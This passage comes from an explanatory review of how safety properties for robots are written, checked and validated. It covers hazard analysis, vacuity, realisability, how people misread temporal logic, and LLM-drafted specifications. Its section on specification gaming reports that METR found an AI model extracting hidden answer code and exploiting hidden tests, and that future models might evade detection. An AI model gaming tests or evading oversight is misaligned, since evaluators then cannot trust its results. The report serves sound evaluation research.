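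- **Omission:** no message arrives.
- **Commission:** a message reports a person who isn't there.
- **Early:** the message arrives before the program is ready to read it.
- **Late:** the message describes where the person was a second ago.
- **Value:** the message reports three metres when the person is thirty centimetres away.

Each answer can suggest a property. *Omission*, for example, suggests that the robot must stop if it receives no distance reading for half a second. *Value* points to a danger that the program can't detect from one message, because it would respond correctly to a wrong number. An STPA analyst could find the same error by asking why a stop command might be missing, but the guide word leads to it directly from the message. An analyst using the guide word still has to trace the error's effects to find out whether it would hurt anyone.

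### A robot that helps people dress

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) traces the results of a hazard analysis through to formal properties for a robot that helps someone put on a garment. The robot has to find the garment, approach the person and guide their arm into the sleeve. Earlier researchers had examined the mistakes the person might make and applied the SHARD guide words to the robot's design. Others then wrote 146 requirements in English to deal with the hazards. Chakraborty and colleagues translated these into FRETISH, the structured English that FRET converts into temporal logic.

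An expert on robot-assisted dressing first reviewed all 146 requirements. Two researchers then wrote the translations, and the dressing expert and a FRET expert checked every one. The work took ten weeks and included about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert about unclear requirements, an average of about four minutes for each of the 146. The researchers didn't record how many points needed clarification or how much the answers changed their drafts.

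The researchers ended up with 117 unique FRETISH requirements. These covered every original English requirement, but some of the originals contained several demands and others turned out to mean the same thing. One original requirement covered a person getting in the robot's way, with suggestions to track the person, warn them at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. The researchers split it into three. One part, which requires the robot to pause and remind the person to keep still if a collision is possible, had the same formal text as a requirement from another stage of dressing.

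Eighty-two of the 117 used the timing "immediately" or "before", and only seven used "eventually" or gave no timing. The latter group is a much smaller share than in the case studies by Farrell and colleagues. The difference may reflect how close this robot works to a person's body, or how often the researchers could ask an expert about timing. "Immediately" means only that the response comes in the same step of the model as its trigger, so it doesn't show that the real robot reacts without delay.

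The expert also had to turn vague phrases into numbers, drawing on experience with dressing experiments in the laboratory. "Timely" became within 30 seconds in some requirements and within 5 ticks (steps of the model) in another. A requirement to detect possible collisions between the robot and the person with "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. If the robot faced ten possible collisions and had an independent 90% chance of detecting each, it would miss at least one about 65% of the time. The original wording is too vague to determine whether that is acceptable to the person getting dressed.

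Translating the requirements into formal text lost some of their meaning. One required the robot to listen for speech while giving spoken feedback, and another required it to stop talking when the person speaks. Both became the same formal text: if the robot detects speech during its feedback, it stops the feedback. A robot that switched off its microphone whenever it talked would satisfy this text, even though the person could not interrupt it. Chakraborty and colleagues recognise that the shared text doesn't distinguish listening for speech from responding to it.

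They then used FRET to check realisability, that is, whether any system could satisfy the requirements whatever its environment did. In four of their six categories of requirements, FRET found violations in the first state. They concluded that the requirements lacked assumptions about how the robot starts. Several checks ran out of time and one crashed, so further conflicts may remain.

The tool also found a conflict over confirming commands. Under one requirement, the robot had to confirm any ambiguous or risky command immediately. Under two others, it had to use more than one means of communication before confirming when speech was incomplete or the room was noisy. If someone mumbles an ambiguous command, the robot cannot do both. The researchers proposed changing the first requirement so that the robot would also use several means of communication before confirming an ambiguous or risky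 command. They repeated the check but did not report the outcome, so it is unclear whether the repair worked. On its own, the revised requirement no longer obliges the robot to confirm such a command.

As with the aircraft engine controller, writing the requirements in FRETISH exposed missing content, but a person had to supply it, including the number for "timely". FRET also didn't flag the duplicate text about speech. The study covers only one robot and one dressing expert, so it can't show how often such problems occur elsewhere, and a different expert might have chosen 10 seconds or 99%. The researchers also didn't test whether the original list of hazards was complete, or whether a robot that satisfied all 117 requirements would be safe to use.

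A second robot shows that a verified threshold may not be enough to prevent the hazard it was derived from. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) started with a hazard analysis requirement that a robot inspecting nuclear sites "maintain a safe distance from obstacles". They turned this into a rule that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, and verified that the agent responsible for stopping it follows the rule. If such a robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, 5 centimetres is enough only at speeds below about 0.3 metres per second. Benjumea and colleagues were demonstrating an architecture and do not claim to have verified the robot's overall safety. But a reader who saw only the original requirement and the word "verified" might assume that somebody had shown 5 centimetres to be safe.

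### Specifications as a source of hazard

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that can arise even when the vehicle works as its designers intended. Safety from these hazards is called the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or software that departs from its specification.

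The standard lists two sources of such hazards. One is a component that performs too poorly, such as a camera that can't see well in fog. The other is an insufficient specification, which leads to dangerous behaviour when the vehicle meets a triggering condition. In these terms, Uber's test car in Tempe had an insufficient specification, and the triggering condition was a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

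ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can deal with a known hazard by improving the design or by restricting where the car may drive. They have to keep searching for unknown hazards, for example through analysis, simulation and road tests, until they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Under the standard, a missing property is therefore a safety problem that developers have to look for, but the standard doesn't give them a way to determine when they have found every missing property.

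### Whether complete specifications exist

KAOS defines a set of properties as complete if, together with the assumptions, it guarantees every goal. Analysts can prove that a set is complete, but only for the goals they have listed. The definition fits the way requirements engineers often talk about *eliciting* requirements, as if customers already have them and developers need only ask the right questions. On this view, a missing property is an oversight that better questions would have prevented.

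*Specifications Don't Exist*, by the formal methods company Galois, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that, outside a few areas, there is reason to believe nobody can write a precise and coherent specification of a whole system. The exceptions include compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems), which are also the areas where formal verification has been most successful. When Galois asked clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, the clients often said they had never thought about it.

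Its main example is the PDF file format, which has a published standard and many working readers. Because users tend to blame the reader when a file won't open, each reader tries to repair faulty files in its own way. Galois could not tell whether most of the files in a large collection of PDFs were good or bad. It spent several years on a formal specification that, by its own account, neither matched existing readers nor defined what they ought to do.

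The essay is about software rather than robots, and it relies on the company's experience instead of a systematic study. Still, a similar problem arises on roads, where human drivers often break the written rules, as the recordings from German motorways suggest, and a self-driving car has to cope with them. Galois' argument is weaker against individual properties, since the company accepts that most systems obey some formal specification in their core functions. For example, a hospital can require that its robot not hit people without having a complete specification of the robot's behavior.

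Each view seems right about part of a specification. The hospital wanted its patients unharmed before anyone asked, but it probably had no opinion on how many seconds a robot may stand in a corridor, so someone will have to decide. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise say that the meaning of "timely" is for domain experts and requirements engineers to decide, and that a tool can't decide it. If a number was chosen rather than discovered, the record should include who chose it and why, so that others can revise it.

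Hollander (2025), in *Spec bugs*, is more pessimistic about finding omissions in advance. He founded Foretellix, which helps others test autonomous systems. He defines a spec bug as a failure of the stated requirements to capture what people want, and claims that spec bugs are obvious once discovered but that nobody can list them beforehand. In his main example, a stationary delivery robot blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the sidewalk. Hollander thinks that probably nobody had considered that a robot could be unsafe while doing nothing.

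STPA might have caught this case, because it has analysts consider what happens if a stop command lasts too long. But an analyst would also have had to think of a wheelchair user who needed that particular spot, which is easy after reading about the incident. A fair test of Hollander's claim would need analysts who had never heard of the incident.

Hollander recommends running huge numbers of simulated scenarios that vary many conditions in combination, such as weather, road layout, equipment faults and local rules, and generalising from each spec bug found. His company sells products for this kind of testing, so it benefits if people believe that requirements written in advance are never enough. Testers also need a way to recognise a bad outcome in simulation. A check for collisions alone would pass a robot that never moved. Hollander recommends looking for earlier warning signs too, but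 somebody has to decide what those signs are.

### How many hazards these analyses find

There is little evidence on how many hazards such analyses find. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older techniques. Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from a known hazard and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from each component and identifies how it could fail and what would follow.

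Twenty-one students worked in three groups of seven. The groups analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each technique once, on a different system each time, with two hours per analysis.

| Technique | Mean share of the safety requirements reported | Mean share of requirement types covered | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
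| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of all real cases that a method finds. Here, it means each technique's share of the requirements that the students reported across all three techniques, so the figures add up to 100% and don't reflect how many requirements the students overlooked.

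STPA produced the longest lists of requirements but took the most time. Per minute, it produced only about 10% more requirements than FMEA. The researchers sorted the requirements into types partly by using Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA, her own method. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and the researchers had only nine group reports to compare.

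Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a comparison by Leveson and colleagues, who applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. Leveson's team reported hazards that the aerospace industry's recommended process had missed, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because Leveson developed STPA. Even if the result is right, the comparison doesn't show how many hazards both methods missed.

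There is better evidence that writing down safety properties helps to find bugs, and that many teams don't do it. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues report on a Carnegie Mellon University team that tested more than 25 autonomous systems over ten years. Most of the systems had no testable safety specification in their design documents. The paper focuses on five proprietary systems for which the team checked safety properties. Only one, an unmanned ground vehicle, came with a concrete safety specification. The team sent it altered messages and found 27 bugs, 22 of which it would have missed if it had only watched for crashes.

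That result shows the value of the written properties, but not how many were missing. Even a short property can be wrong. In ArduPilot, a software platform for drones, Zizyte and colleagues found cases where the speed in each direction stayed under the limit but the drone's actual speed exceeded it. For example, with a limit of 5 metres per second, a drone that flies north at 4 and east at 4 is travelling at about 5.7.

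Two teams can estimate how many hazards they have missed by analysing the same robot separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 30 may be about half of all the hazards, which would make 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different hazards, which leaves about ten that neither team found. This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams tend to overlook the same unusual dangers, such as a robot that causes harm by standing still, the estimate will be too low.

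## Properties that are satisfied for the wrong reason

A hospital delivery robot that stays parked can satisfy G ¬collision (the robot never collides). Hospital staff would soon notice that no medicine was arriving, but the robot's developers might take longer. A model checker produces a counterexample when a property fails, but when the property holds, it normally produces no explanation, even if the property holds for a reason that nobody would accept.

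### Passing without doing the job

Suppose a mistake in the corridor robot's model keeps person_detected false in every state. The property G(person_detected → F stop_commanded) then holds because the robot never has to respond. G(person_detected → F on_fire) also holds for the same reason. This is called vacuous satisfaction. The trigger never occurs, so the property holds whatever response it requires.

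The parked robot passes for another reason. G ¬collision has no trigger, and its specification lacks a liveness property, such as

G(order_waiting → F delivered)

The parked robot violates this property the first time a ward orders something.

A robot can also escape a duty by making an assumption false. This is a known danger in reactive synthesis, where a tool builds a controller automatically from its specification. Developers usually have to give the tool some assumptions, since no controller can deliver medicine through a corridor that stays blocked forever. Suppose they write

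G F path_clear → F delivered

Suppose a tool has to produce a controller that satisfies the formula "if the path keeps becoming clear, however long the robot waits, then the robot eventually delivers." A porter has left a linen trolley in the corridor and can wheel it out only past the robot. The tool may produce a controller that drives the robot up to the trolley and keeps it there. The porter then can't get the trolley out, so the path never clears, and the formula is true even though the robot never delivers anything.

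Developers can test for this by asking the tool for a controller whose only task is to make the assumption false. If one exists, it satisfies "assumption → φ" for every φ, even an impossible one. They should repeat the test from every state the robot can reach, because the robot may get its chance only after a porter leaves a trolley in the wrong place. One repair is to weaken the assumption so that the robot can't defeat it:

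G F(path_clear ∨ robot_blocking) → F delivered

A robot that blocks the trolley forever now makes the assumption true, so it still has to deliver.

### Four checks on a draft specification

Tools can detect some of these problems before anyone relies on a proof. Rozier describes checks for a specification's satisfiability, vacuity, realisability and coverage.

A specification φ is satisfiable if at least one run makes it true. A tool can check this by trying to prove ¬φ of a universal model, which contains every possible sequence of values for the atomic propositions. If the proof fails, the counterexample is a run that satisfies φ. Rozier recommends checking that each property is satisfiable, that its negation is too, and that all of a system's properties can be satisfied together. If no run satisfies ¬φ, then φ is true of every possible system, so developers learn nothing about their own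 system by proving it.

Testing the properties together matters because a conflict may appear only in the full set. Consider three rules for a security robot:

G F at_charger

F G patrolling

G ¬(at_charger ∧ patrolling)

Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger, must at some point start patrolling and never stop, and must never patrol while at the charger. Any two of these rules are compatible, but no run satisfies all three.

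In the worst case, the time known algorithms need for this check grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but many practical cases are much easier. Rozier's experiments also found that symbolic model checkers, which process whole sets of states at once, always gave the right answer, while none of the tools then available that examined states one at a time was always right.

When a large specification is unsatisfiable, developers also need to know which requirements clash. *STLSat* (2026), which presents a satisfiability checker for signal temporal logic, reports that researchers have mainly explored how to extract the clashing requirements for LTL, and that no framework is known to do this for signal temporal logic.

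A vacuity check looks for a part of the formula that doesn't affect the result. Ben-David and Kupferman explain in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that most vacuity algorithms change the specification and observe the effect. For the corridor property, a tool can replace "F stop_commanded" with "false", which gives G ¬person_detected. If the model satisfies this stronger formula, the original passed only because the detector never reported anyone. Each replacement requires another run of the model checker.

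*Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, describes vacuity detection as a search for properties that developers could strengthen without making them fail. The result depends on how the developers wrote the property. If a tool replaces ¬collision with "false" in G ¬collision, it gets G false, which fails for every system, so the tool doesn't flag the parked robot. If the developers had written G(moving → ¬collision), the same replacement would give G ¬moving, which the parked robot satisfies, so the tool would report a vacuous pass.

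In the 1990s, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM developed an early method for detecting vacuity. They reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure comes from one team's work on hardware, so the rate for robots could be quite different.

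Ben-David and Kupferman write that vacuity results vary in importance and that users sometimes see them as meaningless. For example, suppose a property lets the robot respond to a person either by commanding a stop or by cutting power to its motor. If the robot always commands a stop, a tool can report that the motor cut-off makes no difference. The developers may be happy to keep the cut-off as a backup, even though it is never needed in the model.

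*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* considers how to find vacuity in formulas before there is a system to check them against. For example, one rule might require the robot to sound a tone if it detects a person while docked, and another might require the detector to be off whenever the robot is docked. No system that obeys both rules will ever sound the tone. Rozier cautions that this approach misses many errors. If a modelling mistake disables the detector, for instance, that can be found only once there is a model.

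Developers can't always build a system that meets a satisfiable specification. This formula requires the robot to command a stop in exactly those states that come just before it detects a person:

G(stop_commanded ↔ X person_detected)

Some runs can satisfy a property that no controller can guarantee, for example because the controller would have to know who was about to walk around the corner. A realisability check catches this error. The check treats the specification as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the controller chooses the outputs. The specification is realisable if the controller can win whatever the environment does. This check exposed missing start-up assumptions in the dressing robot's requirements.

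The check can take a very long time for LTL in general. Rozier gives its complexity as 2ExpTime-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. If the number of steps is 2^(2ⁿ), for example, adding one to n squares it. Many tools therefore accept only a restricted class of formulas, GR(1), for which faster methods exist. One such tool, RATSY, lets the person who wrote the specification explore it by playing the game interactively.

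A specification can also be realisable for the wrong reason. The original trolley formula is realisable if the controller can keep the path blocked, even if delivery is impossible.

Coverage is the least settled of the four. Rozier describes it informally as whether a set of properties accounts for all of the system's behaviours, but researchers define "behaviours" in several ways. Each definition needs its own method of measurement, so the effort required depends on the definition. Coverage checks have still been useful in industry, for instance on the requirements for an aeroplane's control system. They can reveal, for example, that a drawer controller was left out of every property.

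### Breaking the model on purpose

One way to measure coverage is mutation, in which developers deliberately break the model, usually in one small way at a time, and run the checks again. If every property still passes, none of them constrains the behaviour that changed. Researchers did much the same to a verified server when they disabled a feature of IronFleet by changing seven lines of its code.

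For the corridor robot, with G(person_detected → F stop_commanded) as its only property, the results might be:

| Change to the model | Does the property fail? |
|---|---|
| The robot never commands a stop. | yes |
| The robot waits ten minutes after detecting a person before it commands a stop. | no |
| The robot drives with its medicine drawer open. | no |
| The robot plays a different tune when it arrives. | no |

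The property catches only one of the four changes. The ten-minute wait shows that the property lacks a deadline, and the open drawer shows that another property is missing. The tune probably doesn't matter, but a tool can't determine that, so a person has to review the changes that no property caught.

Mutation can produce many versions, and some are a waste of time. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) use mutation for teaching in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, and note that ordinary mutation can produce versions that are trivial, redundant or identical in function to the original. Mutation also can't break something that the model leaves out. If the model contains no people, no change to it can represent a detector that misses a patient on the floor.

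### What the checks cannot find

All of these checks compare the specification with itself or with the model. A property can therefore pass every one of them and still be the wrong property. Among the corridor robot's four versions of the response pattern, the one the developers proved, G(person_detected → F stop_commanded), permitted every failure considered. In a reasonable model of the robot's stopping software, it does well on all four checks:

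- It is satisfiable, because the robot can detect a person and then command a stop. Its negation is also satisfiable, because a faulty robot could detect a person and never command one.
- It is not vacuous if the detector sometimes reports a person and the robot sometimes drives all night without needing to stop.
- It is realisable, because a controller can command a stop whenever it receives a detection.
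- It covers the stopping function, because the property fails if the developers remove the stop command from the model.

The robot can still run over a patient its detector has missed.

Better versions of these checks wouldn't solve the problem. If a developer replaces the name person_detected with balloon_detected everywhere in φ and M, every check gives the same result as before. Developers therefore can't tell from the results whether the hospital needs a robot that stops for people or one that stops for balloons.

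### Asking people to read formulas

Somebody therefore has to read the property and compare it with what people want. How well this works depends partly on whether the reader understands the logic.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither he nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it. The team then ran four rounds of tests over two years. In the first, 90 students on a university logic course wrote questions and answered one another's, which helped the team find likely misconceptions. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

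The participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. They also judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula. The error rates for translation were:

| Group | Wrong when translating LTL into English | Wrong when translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G. Without the G, the corridor property becomes person_detected → F stop_commanded, which applies only to the first state of a run. A robot that started its shift in an empty corridor could ignore everyone it met and still satisfy the property.

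Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 also misunderstood "until", thinking that "x until y" doesn't require y to happen. Someone with this misconception would not realise that lid_locked U badge_read requires a nurse to scan a badge eventually.

Even people who study these errors can make them. One formula participants wrote by mistake was (G red) U ¬red. Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable, but a run that starts with the red light off satisfies it. A satisfiability checker would have returned such a run.

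A follow-up study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, included researchers at a symposium on a version of LTL for runs that end. The researchers got about a third of their formulas wrong, and students new to temporal logic got about two-thirds wrong. The groups answered different sets of questions, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but both are high given that the rest of a verification depends on the formula.

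To validate a specification, a reader must translate the formula correctly and also work out whether everything it permits is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's movements. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it led to a blue win, which required blue to avoid the red players, reach a flag and bring it home.

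For each of 30 cases, participants chose whether the specification was valid, no plan could satisfy it, or some plan that satisfied it would let blue lose. They received practice questions with feedback and earned money for correct answers. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

Half of the specifications in the experiment were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would score about 50%. The average participant scored slightly lower. Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid specifications and for those that allowed blue to lose. Siu, Leahy and Mann suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer who did the same with the corridor property would approve it after picturing a robot that detects someone and stops promptly.

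People familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred specifications translated into English, with each condition on its own line, to raw formulas or decision trees. However, the format made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy. This suggests that translating formulas into English won't be enough by itself to improve accuracy, at least for readers like these.

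The experiment used an invented game that was new to the participants. A hospital engineer who knew her robot well, and had more than a few dollars at stake, might do better. But real specifications are often longer than the experiment's, which had 17 to 49 symbols. Siu, Leahy and Mann also searched the literature for papers claiming that people can interpret specifications in temporal logic. None of the 25 relevant papers they found had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

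### Training reviewers and showing them examples

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning as a way to train people better, but it did not solve the problem.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues instead built an online tutor that gives people repeated practice. It alters a correct formula to match a known misconception, for example by removing a G, and offers the result as a wrong answer. A learner who chooses that answer sees a run on which the two formulas differ. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. About 29% of the wrong answers matched the misconception about a missing G. These figures show what learners find hard, but not whether the tutor made them better at reviewing specifications.

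Siu, Leahy and Mann recommend that researchers try showing people examples alongside a specification. STL Debugger, for example, generates a signal that satisfies the user's formula, which may reveal that the formula permits something the user didn't intend. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that the tool helped the paper's authors, who have backgrounds in logic, refine their formulas. This is encouraging but less convincing than a controlled comparison.

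People can also judge example runs instead of the formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a tool keeps several candidate formulas and looks for a run that satisfies some of them and violates others. In its example, the user wants a robot to deliver an object after picking it up. The tool shows a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the run, which rules out a candidate that allowed it.

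This helps because a reviewer may not notice that F has no deadline, but she'll probably object to a run in which a robot detects a patient at 9:00 and commands its stop at 9:10. But the method assumes that she knows what behaviour she wants, and it shows her only what the propositions describe. If person_detected is the only proposition about people, a run in which the detector misses a patient looks the same as one in which the corridor is empty.

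### Systems that search for loopholes

A robot with a disabled detector satisfies its property by accident. A learned system may find a way to satisfy its property without doing the job, because training rewards whatever raises its score. Researchers call this specification gaming. It can happen without a formal specification. Software tests also specify what a program should do, and a program that reads the expected answers passes them for the wrong reason.

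METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

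METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts:

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
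|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR's standard method is to count cheating attempts as failures, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

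The model's behaviour was the same under all three scoring rules. Only the definition of "success" changed, much as the corridor property changes when its developers redefine person_detected. METR's preferred definition excludes cheating, but applying it requires detecting the cheating, so an exploit that nobody notices counts as a success under every rule in the table.

A fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret, because the property G ¬cheating_detected is true both of a model that never cheats and of one that cheats in ways the detector misses. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less undesirable behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. It says ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing doesn't provide.

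## Properties mined from behaviour or written by language models

Writing properties by hand is slow, and even people who know the logic often get the formulas wrong. Researchers have therefore tried to have computers draft them, either by inferring properties from a system's existing behaviour or by having a language model translate English descriptions.

### Rules inferred from logs

Specification mining infers likely properties from a program's code or from records of its runs. According to *Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs* (2021), Ammons and colleagues introduced it in 2002 to recover the rules of software protocols. Many miners use templates much like specification patterns, fill the blanks with every combination of events in the logs, and discard any candidate that a log contradicts. One such tool, Texada, accepts any LTL template. *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal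 Logic* (2022) explains that the formulas Texada returns are true of all the logged runs.

Suppose the corridor robot's developers have logs of three deliveries:

| Delivery | Events, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | leave, person_detected, stop_commanded, arrive |
| 2 | leave, enter_lift, arrive |
| 3 | leave, enter_lift, person_detected, stop_commanded, arrive |

They use two templates, "whenever a happens, b happens later" and "once a has happened, b never happens later". With five kinds of event, there are 20 ways to fill each template with two different events, which gives 40 candidates. The logs rule out 25 of them. The 15 survivors include these two:

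G(person_detected → F stop_commanded)

G(person_detected → G ¬enter_lift)

The first is the property the developers have already proved. The second means that once the robot detects a person, it never enters a lift for the rest of the delivery. This is false, and it held in the first three deliveries only because the robot happened to meet nobody on its way to the lift. A fourth delivery, in which the robot stops for a nurse and then takes the lift, would refute it.

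Some miners try to measure how much evidence a rule has. *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) counts a rule's support, the number of times the logs could have falsified it but didn't. The lift rule has a support of two, and the paper's tool accepts a rule with a support of one. Daikon, which looks for relations between variables, also calculates the probability that a property holds by chance. In an example from *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models* (2019), Daikon can infer that x + y = 4 from the (x, y) values (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 0).

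Longer logs would remove the lift rule, but the mined properties would still describe what the robot does rather than what it should do. Suppose the robot's drawer has a faulty latch and is open on every journey. A miner would return G(moving → drawer_open), and developers who checked the next version against this rule would reject the repaired robot. Like a runtime monitor, a miner also receives no event when the detector misses a patient.

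Mined rules are still useful for comparing a system with its own past. If an old rule fails after a software update, the system's behaviour has changed, and a developer can check whether anyone intended the change. *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models* uses Daikon's properties to detect when a component misbehaves and trace how the problem spreads. A strange rule can also prompt a good question that nobody had considered. The rule about lifts, for example, might lead a developer to ask whether the robot should share a lift with a patient.

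Miners can get closer to what people want if people label the runs. At a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, Daniel Neider described a method in which an engineer writes part of a formula and supplies examples of desired and undesired behaviour. A program completes the formula to fit the examples. The seminar's report (Chechik, Kang and colleagues, in *Specification Engineering*) summarises his talk. Software tests are another source of judgements, because each one records a result that somebody expected. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026) gives a language model the tests but not the program's code, so the model can't simply describe what the code does.

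### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose a nurse writes, "If someone is in the way, the robot should wait until the path is clear." A language model might turn this into temporal logic in five steps:

1. **Extract the propositions.** "Someone is in the way" becomes person_detected, "wait" becomes stopped, and "the path is clear" becomes path_clear.
2. **Choose a form.** After the first condition, the second must hold until the third.
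3. **Generate the formula.** The result is G(person_detected → (stopped W path_clear)).
4. **Check it.** A parser confirms that the formula is grammatical. If the robot's model includes braking, a model checker will find a violation, because a moving robot cannot be stationary in the same state in which it first detects someone.
5. **Ask a person.** The language model asks the nurse how quickly the robot must stop. It might also show her a run in which the robot waits all night behind a visitor who has fallen asleep in a chair.

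The first step replaces the nurse's "someone" with whatever the detector reports. The check in step four won't reveal this, and she will notice only if somebody asks her about people the detector misses.

### Three scenarios with people and robots

Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, tested a similar pipeline on descriptions of a coffee delivery, a transport task guided by a person, and a factory production line. They wrote reference answers by hand, consisting of 71 requirements, 52 of which their formal model could express, and 72 queries for those 52. Each query asks a statistical model checker, which simulates many runs, for the probability that a condition becomes true within a time limit. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview carried out every stage:

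| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Extract requirements from the description | found 43 of the 71 reference requirements, at least in part |
| Identify the requirements that the formal model can express | classified 63 of 71 correctly |
| Translate those requirements into queries | 56 of 72 queries counted as correct |

The 77.8% accuracy reported for the pipeline in the paper's summary is the accuracy of the last stage alone. The researchers tested each stage separately, using their own reference answers as its input, to keep errors from accumulating. If the stages ran in sequence and their errors were independent, about 44% of the expressible requirements would become correct queries (0.61 × 0.94 × 0.78). This is a rough estimate, partly because one requirement can need several queries.

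Even the 77.8% depends on a language model acting as judge. Of the 72 queries, 69 compiled and 25 matched the reference text exactly. The judge accepted 31 of the other 44 that compiled, including all 25 from the factory scenario but only 6 of 19 from the other two. Some of these decisions were easy, such as treating A ∧ B as equivalent to B ∧ A. In other cases, the reference query checked a robot's position and the generated one checked whether its software had finished the relevant action. The two may be equivalent in the formal model, but a real robot can register a delivery as finished without having reached the ward.

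In the extraction stage, the model often left out guarantees that a task will finish, conditions that prevent endless loops, and ways to detect failures. It did worst on the guided transport task, where it missed 15 of 26 requirements, including ones about battery charge and human fatigue. It also added plausible rules that were not in the text, such as keeping a safe distance when following someone. Tagliaferro and colleagues reasonably count these additions as errors, since they were testing extraction. But a hospital might well want the safe-distance rule, so the same score would be a poor measure of whether the model helps people choose properties.

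The second stage can also remove requirements that people need. For example, the researchers' formal model doesn't represent physical damage, so the pipeline would probably discard a requirement not to damage the furniture. Developers who look only at the final queries would never see that requirement.

### Requirements with probabilities

*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends NASA's requirements tool, FRET, so that a sentence in its structured English can include a probability. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, translate each sentence into a formal requirement.

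Mavridou and colleagues put the probability after the condition in a requirement, so that a system can't satisfy the requirement vacuously. Suppose the corridor robot meets someone on 5% of its journeys and never stops. It satisfies the requirement "with probability at least 0.9, whenever the robot detects a person, it eventually stops," because on 95% of journeys there is nobody to stop for. It violates the requirement if the probability comes after the condition, as in "whenever the robot detects a person, with probability at least 0.9 it eventually stops."

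They collected 391 requirements from published research, a public benchmark and the aerospace company RTX, which supplied 21 for an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands autonomously. The extended language could express 334 of them (85%), including all 21 from RTX. Of the 57 it could not express, 46 needed a time-limited "until" or a time window that starts in the future, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units from now". Like the match rates for specification patterns, these figures measure only how much the language can express.

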